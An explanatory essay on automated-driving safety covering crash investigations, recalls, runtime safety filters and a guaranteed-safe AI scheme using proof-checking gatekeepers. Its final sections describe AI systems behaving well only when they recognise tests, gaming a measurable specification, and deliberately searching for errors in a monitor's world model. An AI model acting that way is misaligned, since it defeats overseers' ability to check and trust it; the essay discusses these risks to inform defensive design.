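A UN working party approved a broader draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026, with a vote by its parent body planned for June. The draft would require manufacturers to provide a safety management system, a documented safety case, track and road tests, and reports on how the cars perform in use. Manufacturers can supply the tests and reports for any of the three families of system. The safety case is easier to write for a car with an explicit model, because its manufacturer can state the assumed braking strength and show the measurements that support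 it.

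## Which failures can be foreseen?

Engineers can foresee some failures in every type of system, with varying precision. A written model fails when an assumption is false or the engineers left something out. A learned model fails where it had little data, so engineers know roughly where to look. An end-to-end policy may depend on any pattern in its training data, including ones nobody noticed.

### Monitoring the assumptions

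The braking proof relies on assumptions about the reaction delay, the braking strength, and the measured gap and speed, so engineers know to watch these. Software can check some of these assumptions against measurements while the car drives, which engineers call assumption monitoring. If the car brakes fully but slows at only 4 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 8, the software can switch to the longer safe gap for wet roads.

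The monitor's warning may come too late. In the wet-road crash, the car first brakes hard 25 metres from the obstacle. After 0.3 seconds it has slowed by 1.2 metres per second instead of the expected 2.4, and the monitor detects the error. But by then the car is 19 metres from the obstacle and needs 44 metres to stop. Ordinary driving would not have revealed the problem earlier, because a car that brakes gently slows equally well on wet and dry roads. Engineers therefore need an indirect sign of a slippery road, such as a rain sensor, but relying on one adds another assumption, since a rain sensor won't detect ice left from the day before.

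When engineers leave a factor out of the model, no monitor checks for it directly. Other monitors can give a useful warning only if the factor disturbs something the model tracks before it causes harm. Suppose the engineers forgot that brakes weaken as they heat up. On a long descent, the car would slow less than the equations predict, and a monitor that compares predicted and measured speeds would detect the difference without identifying the cause. The same monitor would miss a flooded underpass, because equations that contain only gap and speed stay accurate until the car reaches the water.

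A list of assumptions can be incomplete. A company that monitored every published assumption of RSS, Mobileye's driving rules, would still have missed the unstated assumption that Koopman and colleagues found in the RSS proof.

So the claim that explicit models fail predictably holds for assumptions that someone has listed and can measure in time, provided someone acts on the list.

### What Uber's software assumed about pedestrians

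On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in emergencies. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

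The software sorted each object into a class and used the class to predict where the object would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. It never assigned the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk, though it could infer a crossing from the person's movements if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. But whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored the object's earlier movements.

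| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
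| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had detected the woman in time. When the software first classified her as a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres away, based on its recorded speeds, and could have stopped in about 42 metres within its own braking limits. The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away. It then delayed braking for one second, a precaution Uber had added against false alarms. After the delay, it planned only a gradual slowdown because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

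The NTSB judged that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. It also criticized Uber for not managing a risk the company should have anticipated. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. The fleet had driven this 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, or up to 560,000 miles.

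The assumption about pedestrians was therefore explicit, often false and known to be false. Someone reading that rule alone might still have underestimated the danger, since the software could sometimes predict a mid-block crossing. The failure also required the rules that discarded an object's history and treated unknown objects as stationary. Engineers reviewing an explicit model have to look for such combinations of rules as well as single bad assumptions. The car's engineers could also have monitored how often an object changed class, and had the car slow down when the classification kept changing.

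The explicit design made the repair easier. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, to allow for pedestrians who cross mid-block, and to brake without the one-second wait. When Uber simulated the crash with its newer software, the car recognized the pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time. Volvo, the car's maker, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

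### Where a learned model has little data

Parmar measures the risk from a learned model's errors by averaging them over the situations it meets in use:

risk = average of (share of probability that the model misplaces)

This average, like the coverage of a conformal interval, can hide the dangerous cases. If a model misplaces 0.1% of the probability on dry roads and 50% on ice, and ice makes up 1% of driving, the average is only about 0.6%.

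Model exploitation makes this worse, but engineers can discourage it. Parmar describes two methods for doing so. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward when the model is uncertain, while COMBO uses cautious estimates of long-term reward without measuring uncertainty directly. These methods keep a planner from choosing unfamiliar situations, but they don't help much when an unfamiliar situation arises on its own, as when a road freezes.

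The car's own behaviour can also create unfamiliar situations. Lou Tiancheng, co-founder of the robotaxi company Pony.ai, argues in KrASIA that recordings of human drivers show how people respond to other people, but not to an AI driver that behaves differently. Engineers can foresee this problem for any car that drives unlike a human, but they can't tell from the recordings whether other drivers will yield to it more or take advantage of its caution.

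While driving, a system can compare its learned model's predictions with what happens next, just as it can with a written model, but a warning before the car acts would be more useful. Many learned models assign a probability to each observation, but an alarm triggered by low probability can miss unfamiliar scenes. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) describes a network that was trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then shown photographs of house numbers. The network needed an average of 3.46 bits per pixel value to encode new pictures of the familiar kind but only 2.39 for the house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher probability, so the network rated the unfamiliar pictures as more likely. House numbers are simpler images, and their simplicity raised their probability more than their unfamiliarity lowered it. A camera view in thick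 fog is also simple, so a model might rate it as likely even if fog was absent from its training data.

### Shortcuts and causal confusion

A network trained from examples may learn a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data for the wrong reason. A driving network might learn to expect pedestrians only near painted crossings because most pedestrians in its recordings were there. It would then share the false assumption in Uber's software, but engineers would have no written rule to find and correct.

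Imitation adds a kind of shortcut called causal confusion, in which the policy treats an effect of the driver's action as its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network learns to predict the driver's next action from video frames that show both the road and the dashboard. The light is on in nearly every frame in which the driver is braking, so the network can learn to brake whenever the light is on, regardless of the road.

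This rule does very well on recordings. If the driver brakes once, for 30 of 300 frames, and the light follows the pedal by one frame, the rule is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it is right 99.3% of the time. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after the car brakes, and the network brakes only when the light is on, so the car never brakes. If engineers had covered the dashboard, the network would probably have driven better, despite having less information.

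This can happen in real cars without a dashboard light, because recent video already reveals what the driver was doing. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained driving policies with and without access to past observations. The policy with the history predicted held-out recordings better, scoring 0.83 against 0.99 on a measure where lower is better. In simulation, however, it averaged 6.5 collisions and needed 2.9 interventions, compared with 3.4 and 1.3 for the policy without the history.

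Measuring accuracy on recordings therefore doesn't detect causal confusion, and a confused policy may even score higher. Closed-loop tests can reveal the problem, but only if the car has to start braking by itself. Engineers can also remove a suspicious input, as KE:SAI did when it withheld the car's speed during early training. They can foresee that an imitating policy will find some shortcut of this kind, but they have to experiment to learn which one.

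It is easier to foresee that rare scenes will occur than to foresee what they will be. If an event happens once in 10,000 hours of driving, a random 1,800 hours of recordings has about an 84% chance of containing no example. Even 80,000 hours would contain only about eight. Engineers can add examples of the rare events they think of, but then they depend on a list of those events, as they do with a written model.

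### Can the car recognize that a scene is unfamiliar?

Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognize inputs unlike the training data, so that the system can slow down or hand over control. A detector scores each input, for instance by how confident the network is in its answer or how strongly the input activates it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared many detectors on an image network that recognizes 1,000 kinds of object. A detector called ASH scored a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one about 96% of the time when the unfamiliar pictures were clearly different, such as close-ups of textures. This fell to about 78% when the unfamiliar pictures showed new objects that resembled the known ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

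The cases that are harder to detect matter most on the road. A detector may easily flag a camera covered in mud, but black ice looks much like a wet road.

False alarms also limit what the car can do with a warning. A detector that checks the scene once a second and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary scenes raises 36 false alarms an hour. If a dangerous unfamiliar scene occurs once in 100 hours, the car receives 3,600 false alarms for each real one, so it can't brake hard at every alarm. Uber held back braking for the same reason. Engineers can require several alarms in a row, but this delays the response, and successive frames often share the same error.

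These detectors miss causal confusion entirely. The policy that waits for the brake light fails behind another car on an ordinary road, and its training data contains thousands of similar scenes.

### Recalls and investigations of cars in service

Commercial driving systems mix these designs, and companies disclose little about how. These systems' failures show what can go wrong, but not which architecture is safer.

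On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. In a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, Waymo reported that the car detected water it might be unable to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). While it developed a final remedy, it used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars drove. Later, in May, it suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas, SFist (2026) reported.

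An out-of-distribution alarm would have added little in the April case, because the car had already detected the water on the road. Lou distinguishes four possible faults: a car may misperceive the scene, form the wrong intention, carry out the right intention badly, or mispredict how others will react. In the April case, the car seems to have formed the wrong intention.

Waymo's next recall may have involved two of these faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covered 3,871 vehicles and listed 13 entries into freeway construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributed this to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognize the construction zone, so the fault could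 have been in planning, perception or both. In June it updated the software to recognize construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when the car might be in one. It also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned construction and give them more remote assistance.

Even after Waymo had identified the problem, its cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None caused a collision or injury. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company soon stopped freeway trips nationwide. In November it recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Keeping the cars off freeways works whatever the cause of the fault, but a company can use this kind of remedy only for conditions it can identify before the car meets them.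 It can exclude freeways and planned roadworks from the car's map, but not a roadblock that police set up a minute ago.

The same pattern appeared with school buses. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus with flashing red lights, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software by November 17, 2025, and described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A year later, NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* gives the number of vehicles as 2,895 and notes that most of the reported incidents came after the update.

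Tesla's Full Self-Driving is closer to a pure end-to-end system. Tesla's notes for version 12, released in 2024, describe one network for city driving that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. A human driver still has to supervise it. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas with the system after 58 reports of traffic violations, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. These figures come from a 2026 repost of Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*. A year before this investigation, NHTSA had opened another, covering about 2.4 million Teslas, after four crashes in poor visibility.

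Engineers could have predicted that a system that relies on cameras would have trouble in poor visibility. Failures at red lights are harder to explain, because red lights are among the most common things in any driving data. The network may have missed the light, read the signal for another lane, or followed the car in front. It is impossible to tell which from the crash counts.

Investigators also have to establish whether the system was in control. In July 2026, they confirmed that the driver in one fatal crash had overridden Full Self-Driving (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). Some investigations end without a recall. That same month, NHTSA closed an investigation it had opened in 2022 into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little danger to drivers (Reuters, 2026, *U.S. closes 2022 probe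 into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*).

A fair comparison between the companies would need the miles each system drove on similar roads and a count of the crashes that human drivers prevented. Dividing incidents by fleet size would not be enough, because Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver for much of the day, while a Tesla may be parked or under manual control most of the time. Tesla's drivers also prevent some crashes by taking over.

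## Can an explicit safety layer make an opaque policy safe?

An explicit safety layer can prevent particular kinds of accident even when nobody understands the policy, but only under conditions that engineers must establish separately. The layer sits between the policy and the machine and uses a small model of one hazard, such as hitting the obstacle ahead, to check every action the policy proposes. Engineers can then prove properties of the layer without analyzing the policy.

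### Switching to a backup controller

The classic design is the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller (which may be a neural network), a simpler backup controller that guarantees safety, and a decision module. The module switches to the backup when the network's actions may lead to danger, and switches back once the system is safe and stable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup doesn't have to match the network's abilities. For the braking car, it could be a program that can only stop the car.

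In the traditional Simplex architecture, the backup keeps control permanently after a switch, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). A single false alarm would therefore stop a car from ever driving itself again. Their version returns control to the network and also retrains it after it proposes an unsafe action. They tested it on a rover in a field of obstacles and on a controller for an artificial pancreas.

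Engineers may also want a backup that is too complicated to verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that instead calculates the backup's trajectory while running and always keeps the latest safe one in reserve. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that such run-time checks can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

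NVIDIA now sells carmakers driving software that resembles Simplex. It pairs a safety-certified system for perception and planning with an end-to-end system that runs NVIDIA's Alpamayo model. Each system proposes a trajectory and an arbitration layer picks one, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026). The software provides a Simplex guarantee only if the arbitration layer rejects every trajectory from which the certified system could no longer recover.

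### Blocking actions that could break a rule

Shielding works on rules about sequences of events. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of a robot in an office building that must never be in the conference room while the room is busy:

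always (room busy → robot not in room)

A shield has to look ahead. Suppose the robot needs two steps to leave a room and a meeting can start there at any time. Entering the room while it is empty doesn't break the rule, but a meeting could start before the robot can leave, so the shield has to stop it at the door. To find such cases, a computer works backward from the states that break the rule, as in reachability analysis, and marks every state from which the robot might be unable to avoid them. The shield then blocks every action that could lead to a marked state. If the model guaranteed two steps' notice of each meeting, the shield could let the robot in.

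The same robot also has to visit the break room eventually. A shield can't enforce this by vetoing individual actions, because a robot that keeps postponing the visit never takes an action that breaks the rule.

### Finding the closest permitted action

A barrier-function filter adjusts the proposed action as little as possible. If the network proposes an acceleration u_net, the filter solves this problem at every step:

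minimize (u − u_net)²

subject to h(next state) − h(current state) ≥ −α(h(current state))

Here h is the barrier function, which is non-negative in safe states, and α controls how quickly h may fall. For the braking car, h is the gap that would remain after full braking, d − v²/(2a).

Suppose the car is 100 metres from a stopped van, travelling at 20 metres per second, and the network hasn't noticed the van. It proposes to keep accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. After t seconds the speed is 20 + 2t and the gap is 100 − 20t − t². With brakes that deliver 8 metres per second squared and no reaction delay, the last moment at which full braking still works is when the gap equals the stopping distance:

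100 − 20t − t² = (20 + 2t)²/16

The solution is t ≈ 2.65 seconds, when the car is travelling at 25 metres per second and has 40 metres left. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the last moment to apply them is at about 2.25 seconds, with 50 metres left.

How long the filter waits depends on α. With α(h) = h, the constraint requires only that the next h is not negative. A filter that runs every tenth of a second (again with no delay) then accepts the network's proposals for 2.6 seconds before it has to brake almost as hard as the car can. With α(h) = 0.1h, h may fall by at most a tenth per step. The filter then intervenes after 1.7 seconds, 63 metres from the van. It first reduces the acceleration, starts braking about 0.2 seconds later, and never needs to brake harder than about 7 metres per second squared. Passengers would prefer the second filter, but it overrules the network in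 some situations where waiting would have been safe.

This calculation is easy for one car and one obstacle. Schoellig and colleagues explain that it stays easy for larger machines if the action enters the equations of motion linearly. Finding h is the difficult part. A predictive safety filter avoids much of this difficulty by planning ahead to a small safe set, as a model predictive controller does. It chooses the plan whose first action is closest to the network's proposal. This requires more computation while the machine runs. Model predictive shielding, a version that needs less computation, simulates one fixed backup policy from the next state and accepts the proposed action if the backup would succeed.

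### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as a layer

Mobileye's rules for driving, RSS, can serve as a safety layer because they don't depend on how the car chooses its actions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote them as a formal interpretation of the "duty of care", the legal requirement to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. They started from five common-sense rules: drivers should not hit anyone from behind, should not cut in recklessly, should not take the right of way by force, should be careful where visibility is limited, and should avoid an accident when they can do so without causing another.

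In the case of one car following another, the planner may accelerate or brake as it likes while the gap is safe, as *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second. The follower has a reaction time of half a second, might accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared during it, and then brakes at 6 or more. The leader brakes at no more than 8. The minimum distance is the ground the follower covers while reacting and braking, minus the leader's own braking distance:

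25 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² + 26²/(2 × 6) − 25²/(2 × 8) ≈ 30 metres

If the gap falls below 30 metres, RSS prescribes a "proper response". The following car may not exceed the assumed acceleration during its reaction time, and must then brake at 6 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

When two cars approach head-on in one lane, RSS requires both to brake, but the one on the wrong side must brake harder. If each travels at 20 m/s, and the guaranteed braking is 4 m/s² for the car in its proper lane and 6 m/s² for the other, the safe distance is about 112 metres.

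In dense traffic, the layer calculates a limit on the car's acceleration for each nearby vehicle and applies the lowest limit. This works because the rules never require a car to speed up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that if a car had to accelerate away from a vehicle approaching fast from behind, that requirement could conflict with the need to brake for the car in front.

The proof holds only if other road users stay within the assumed limits. Hasuo says each proof also assumes that nothing from outside its scenario interferes, which he calls the "no comet" assumption. He warns that proper responses can make the ride less comfortable and use more fuel. A well-trained planner should therefore keep enough distance that the layer rarely has to act.

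### Filters for hazards that nobody can write down

RSS needs distances and speeds, but no simple formula says when a robot is about to spill an open bag of sweets. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter for such cases on a learned world model. People label images in which something has gone wrong, and a classifier ℓ learns to give a negative score to z, the model's list of numbers for such an image. Reinforcement learning inside the model then estimates:

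V(z) = min( ℓ(z), the highest V(next z) that any action can achieve )

V is the lowest score the robot will get from now on if it acts as well as it can. A negative V means failure is already unavoidable, so the filter takes over while V is still slightly positive.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The filter reduced the share of attempts that toppled a block from 36% to 20% and raised safe successes from 64% to 80%. A competing method toppled a block in 22% of attempts, but only by leaving 70% of attempts unfinished. On a real arm, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a policy to pick up the bag by the wrong end. The filter cut the number of attempts with a spill by 63.6%, but the robot still spilled something in about a quarter of all attempts. The filter did not worsen the results of a good policy.

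These improvements are large, but they don't guarantee safety. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly computed filter would only ensure that the robot tries to avoid failure in its own representation of the world. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) found that world models can predict harmless outcomes for situations outside their training data, so the filter may miss even the kinds of failure it was trained on.

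Disagreement within an ensemble of learned models doesn't always reveal such errors. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested this with a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast as expected in a slippery zone. The models still agreed after the car entered the zone, and the car crashed. Their filter instead compares each prediction with what the camera shows next. When the error grows, the filter considers a wider range of possible states and acts on the worst of them. In the test, it did this early enough to steer the car away.

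Cao and Bansal also tested the filter on a real arm that threw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images were out of date, their filter prevented twice as many failed throws as the best competing filter. In simulation, it left more tasks unfinished after changes that made the model's predictions worse, partly because the original policy had never learned to resume after an interruption. The filter can react only after a prediction has gone wrong, and they say it provides no formal safety guarantee.

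### What a filter costs when it can't see the hazard

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured how much a filter's performance depends on the information it receives. In their simulation, a planner steers a ball through a maze with one randomly placed block. The camera shows the block, but the ball's position and speed sensors don't. If a filter rejects an action, the ball brakes. The researchers calibrated every filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

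They compared three ways to supply a filter with information from the images. The first uses the planner's own world model. The second adds labels of safe and dangerous actions to that model's training. The third trains a separate network on those labels alone. For reference, another filter received the true positions from the simulator.

| Filter's information | Goals reached | Ran out of time | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
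|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| True positions | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner's world model | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety network | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

The first two columns count only episodes in which the block didn't cut off the goal. With good information, a filter prevented most collisions without reducing the number of goals reached, because the ball reached some goals it would otherwise have missed by crashing. With poor information, the filter made the planner about half as useful.

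The planner's world model had discarded information about the block. Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter that relied on this model never distinguished the two scenes in a pair, so it could catch dangerous actions only by also rejecting the safe ones it confused with them. It rejected 30% of all safe actions, while the separate network rejected 16%.

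The filter met its 2% target overall but accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. The average stayed low because most dangers in the data came from walls. The calibration also used random actions, and the guarantee does not yet cover actions that a planner chooses.

### Repairing the policy instead

Engineers can use the explicit model once, before deployment, to find and correct the policy's dangerous commands, instead of relying on a filter that has to run for as long as the machine does. Kresse and colleagues did this for five learned cruise controllers that follow a car travelling at constant speed, using the repair method described earlier.

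The repaired controllers were provably safe for all time from about 96% of the starting states in which a collision was avoidable. The method needed only a definition of a collision, took about 19 seconds per controller, and changed the commands in 13% of the controller's regions. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, so the repair didn't make the controllers worse at their task. When the researchers instead retrained controllers to avoid collisions, none became completely safe even in tests, and some performed much worse.

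Repair can also find dangers that tests miss. One controller for a small simulated car had no failures in 1,000 test runs, but the analysis could not rule out a collision after three steps. Kresse and colleagues changed 39 regions in 42 seconds and then obtained a proof. Some changes may have been unnecessary because the analysis over-approximates the car's motion.

The method doesn't yet extend to large systems. The cruise-control problem has only two variables, the gap and the relative speed, and the method needs controllers that give one command per region. Engineers would also have to repeat the repair whenever they retrain the policy, whereas a filter can stay in place. And the proof for the cruise controllers no longer applies if the car ahead brakes.

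### When the guarantee fails

A filter's model, like the models in the earlier braking proofs, has to over-approximate reality. Suppose the road in the van example is wet, and the brakes deliver 4 metres per second squared instead of 8. The filter with α(h) = h still intervenes only after 2.6 seconds, and the car hits the van at almost 18 metres per second. A filter whose model used the lower figure would have intervened after 1.5 seconds, 68 metres from the van.

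The filter also needs a safe action to choose. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres in front of a car doing 20 metres per second, the car can't stop in time and the optimization problem has no solution. Engineers can prevent some of these cases by limiting the car to a speed at which it can stop within the distance it can see, in line with the RSS rule on visibility. They also have to decide in advance what the car does when no permitted action exists. It should at least brake fully to make the crash less severe, which Uber's test car in Tempe was not designed to do.

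Stopping isn't always a safe fallback either. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may be hit from behind, and an aeroplane in flight can't stop.

### Perception is still learned

Critics can object that a safety layer leaves the hardest part of the problem, perception, unsolved. If the camera network misses the van, the filter's input shows a clear road, so h is large and the filter passes every proposal while still working as its proof requires. The maze experiment shows that such a miss can happen even when the hazard is plainly visible in the image.

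But guarding against one hazard requires much less perception than the whole task of driving. To brake in time, the layer has to detect whether something solid is in the car's path and measure how far away it is and how fast the gap is closing. Radar can measure the distance and closing speed directly, and the layer doesn't need to identify the object as a cyclist or a lorry. The Tempe crash supports this argument, since Volvo's separate emergency braking usually avoided the collision in simulations, while Uber's software had failed to classify the woman consistently. This evidence concerns a single crash and comes from the system's own manufacturer, but the crash is the kind of case in which a simple layer should help.

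A small set of measurements is also easier to test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that, with independent sensing systems, about 100,000 hours of recordings are enough to support their target of one fatal error in a billion hours. Two such systems that each fail once in about 32,000 hours would fail together once in a billion hours, and 95,000 hours without a failure would support the 32,000-hour rate for each system with 95% confidence.

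But this calculation holds only if the two systems fail independently. If one in a thousand of each system's failures has a cause that also disables the other, such as heavy snow, they fail together about 32 times as often as the target allows. Engineers would need far more than 100,000 hours of recordings to measure such rare joint failures.

The argument for a small model also applies to only one hazard at a time. Radar can't detect the color of a traffic light, and a braking layer wouldn't have stopped Waymo's cars from driving past school buses. Each hazard needs its own rule and its own way of sensing when the rule applies. Guan and colleagues report that some end-to-end driving systems already include safety filters, but they still list safety assurance while the car is driving as an open problem. It seems sensible to start with hazards such as rear-end collisions, which are common,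 easy to define and measurable without the policy's network.

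## Could advanced AI be checked against an explicit world model?

An automatic brake needs a model of only one hazard. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to check much more capable AI in a similar way, including systems that write software, diagnose diseases or run data centres. They call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

- a world model, which predicts what would happen in the world as a result of each output the AI might produce
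- a safety specification, which states in the model's terms which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows that the AI or its output satisfies the specification relative to the model

The guarantee can be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as the verifier gets more computing time. The specification should express the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect of the AI that is relevant to the specification, and should over-approximate those effects where possible.

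### How a gatekeeper would work

In this scheme, the AI's proposals are checked before they take effect. Suppose an AI plans the output of the power stations on an electricity grid. Every hour it proposes a schedule, with a proof that no power line will exceed its limit for any demand within the forecast range. A small program, which some researchers call a gatekeeper, checks the proof against the engineers' model of the grid. If the proof is valid, the schedule runs for an hour. If it is invalid or late, a conventional controller takes over. The AI can be a huge network that nobody understands, because the gatekeeper checks only the schedule and its proof. This is the Simplex architecture with a more capable controller and a larger model.

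Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, however hard the proof was to find. AI has also made proofs much easier to find since they wrote in 2024, as Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. The scheme therefore depends mostly on the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs that the model is wrong while the system runs, and approving each plan for a limited period so that the proof has to cover less of the future.

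They rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table lists their six levels, using a self-driving car as an example.

| Level | World model | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the AI's design | A network that imitates human drivers |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A learned video simulator such as Waymo's |
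| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models written by humans | An AI that proposes many theories of braking and takes the engineers' equations seriously |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, fully audited by human experts | Braking equations with a range of road grip, which engineers have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws | Braking equations that provably cover everything the physics of tyres allows |
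| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | Software that never commands more than a set acceleration, whatever the sensors report |

The assumptions at Level 0 are hidden. A Level 5 specification needs no assumptions because it is so narrow. For example, a limit on a car's acceleration holds on any road, but it doesn't prevent a collision. One system can combine several levels, such as a rigorous model of its own sensors and a looser model of the society around it.

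Specifications vary just as widely, from a rule about one measurable quantity to an account of everything people want. "Never give harmful advice" is hard to formalize because harm depends on many facts about the person receiving the advice, and people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers can substitute something measurable, but a capable AI may then satisfy the measure without serving its purpose. For example, a hospital AI required to keep complaints low could make them harder to file.

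### Modelling people without predicting them

Many specifications depend on what people do, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest a nondeterministic model instead, which gives a set of actions a person might take without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds for every action in the set.

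Suppose the proof assumes only that a pedestrian can move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, so it needs no model of human psychology. A car travelling at 20 metres per second takes 3 seconds to stop, including its half-second delay, and the pedestrian could cover 9 metres in that time. To be safe for every possible movement, the car must therefore slow down for anyone within about 9 metres of its path, which in a city means driving slowly past almost everyone on the pavement. At 10 metres per second, it stops in 1.75 seconds, and the distance falls to about 5 metres.

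### What testing cannot rule out

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can't rule out the possibility that an AI behaves well only when it recognizes that it is being tested. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI systems can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour.

Suppose an AI recognizes 99.9% of tests as tests and behaves well in all of those. If it passes 10,000 tests, only about ten of them show how it behaves when it doesn't recognize a test, and the testers don't know which ones. Ten passes are too few to rule out a 25% failure rate with 95% confidence.

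A gatekeeper largely avoids this problem because it checks every proposal in use. Engineers still have to test the world model, but physical systems such as brakes don't perform differently because someone is measuring them. The advantage shrinks when the model includes people or other AI systems, which may act differently when observed.

An AI could also exploit errors in the gatekeeper's world model. Planners using learned models of games found errors in those models without any intention to deceive, and an AI with a harmful goal could search for errors deliberately. Testing such an AI is therefore not enough, but this argument does not settle whether anyone can build a model that withstands such a search.

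### Does every safety claim need a world model?

Some critics say that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every other safety strategy also relies on beliefs about the world. They add that if no model is accurate enough to show that an AI meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure that it does.

Different safety strategies rely on different beliefs. A laboratory that keeps an AI on a computer without a network connection has to trust its hardware and staff, but it doesn't need a model of everything the AI might do outside. Researchers who train an AI to have good intentions assume that the training will carry over to new situations. That assumption may be false, but it doesn't require them to predict the consequences of each action.

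Neither approach provides a proof, so Dalrymple and colleagues are right if "ensure" means "prove". For other purposes, a weaker assurance that depends on a few well-tested assumptions can be more useful than a proof that depends on thousands of doubtful ones.

### Could people obtain the model and trust it?

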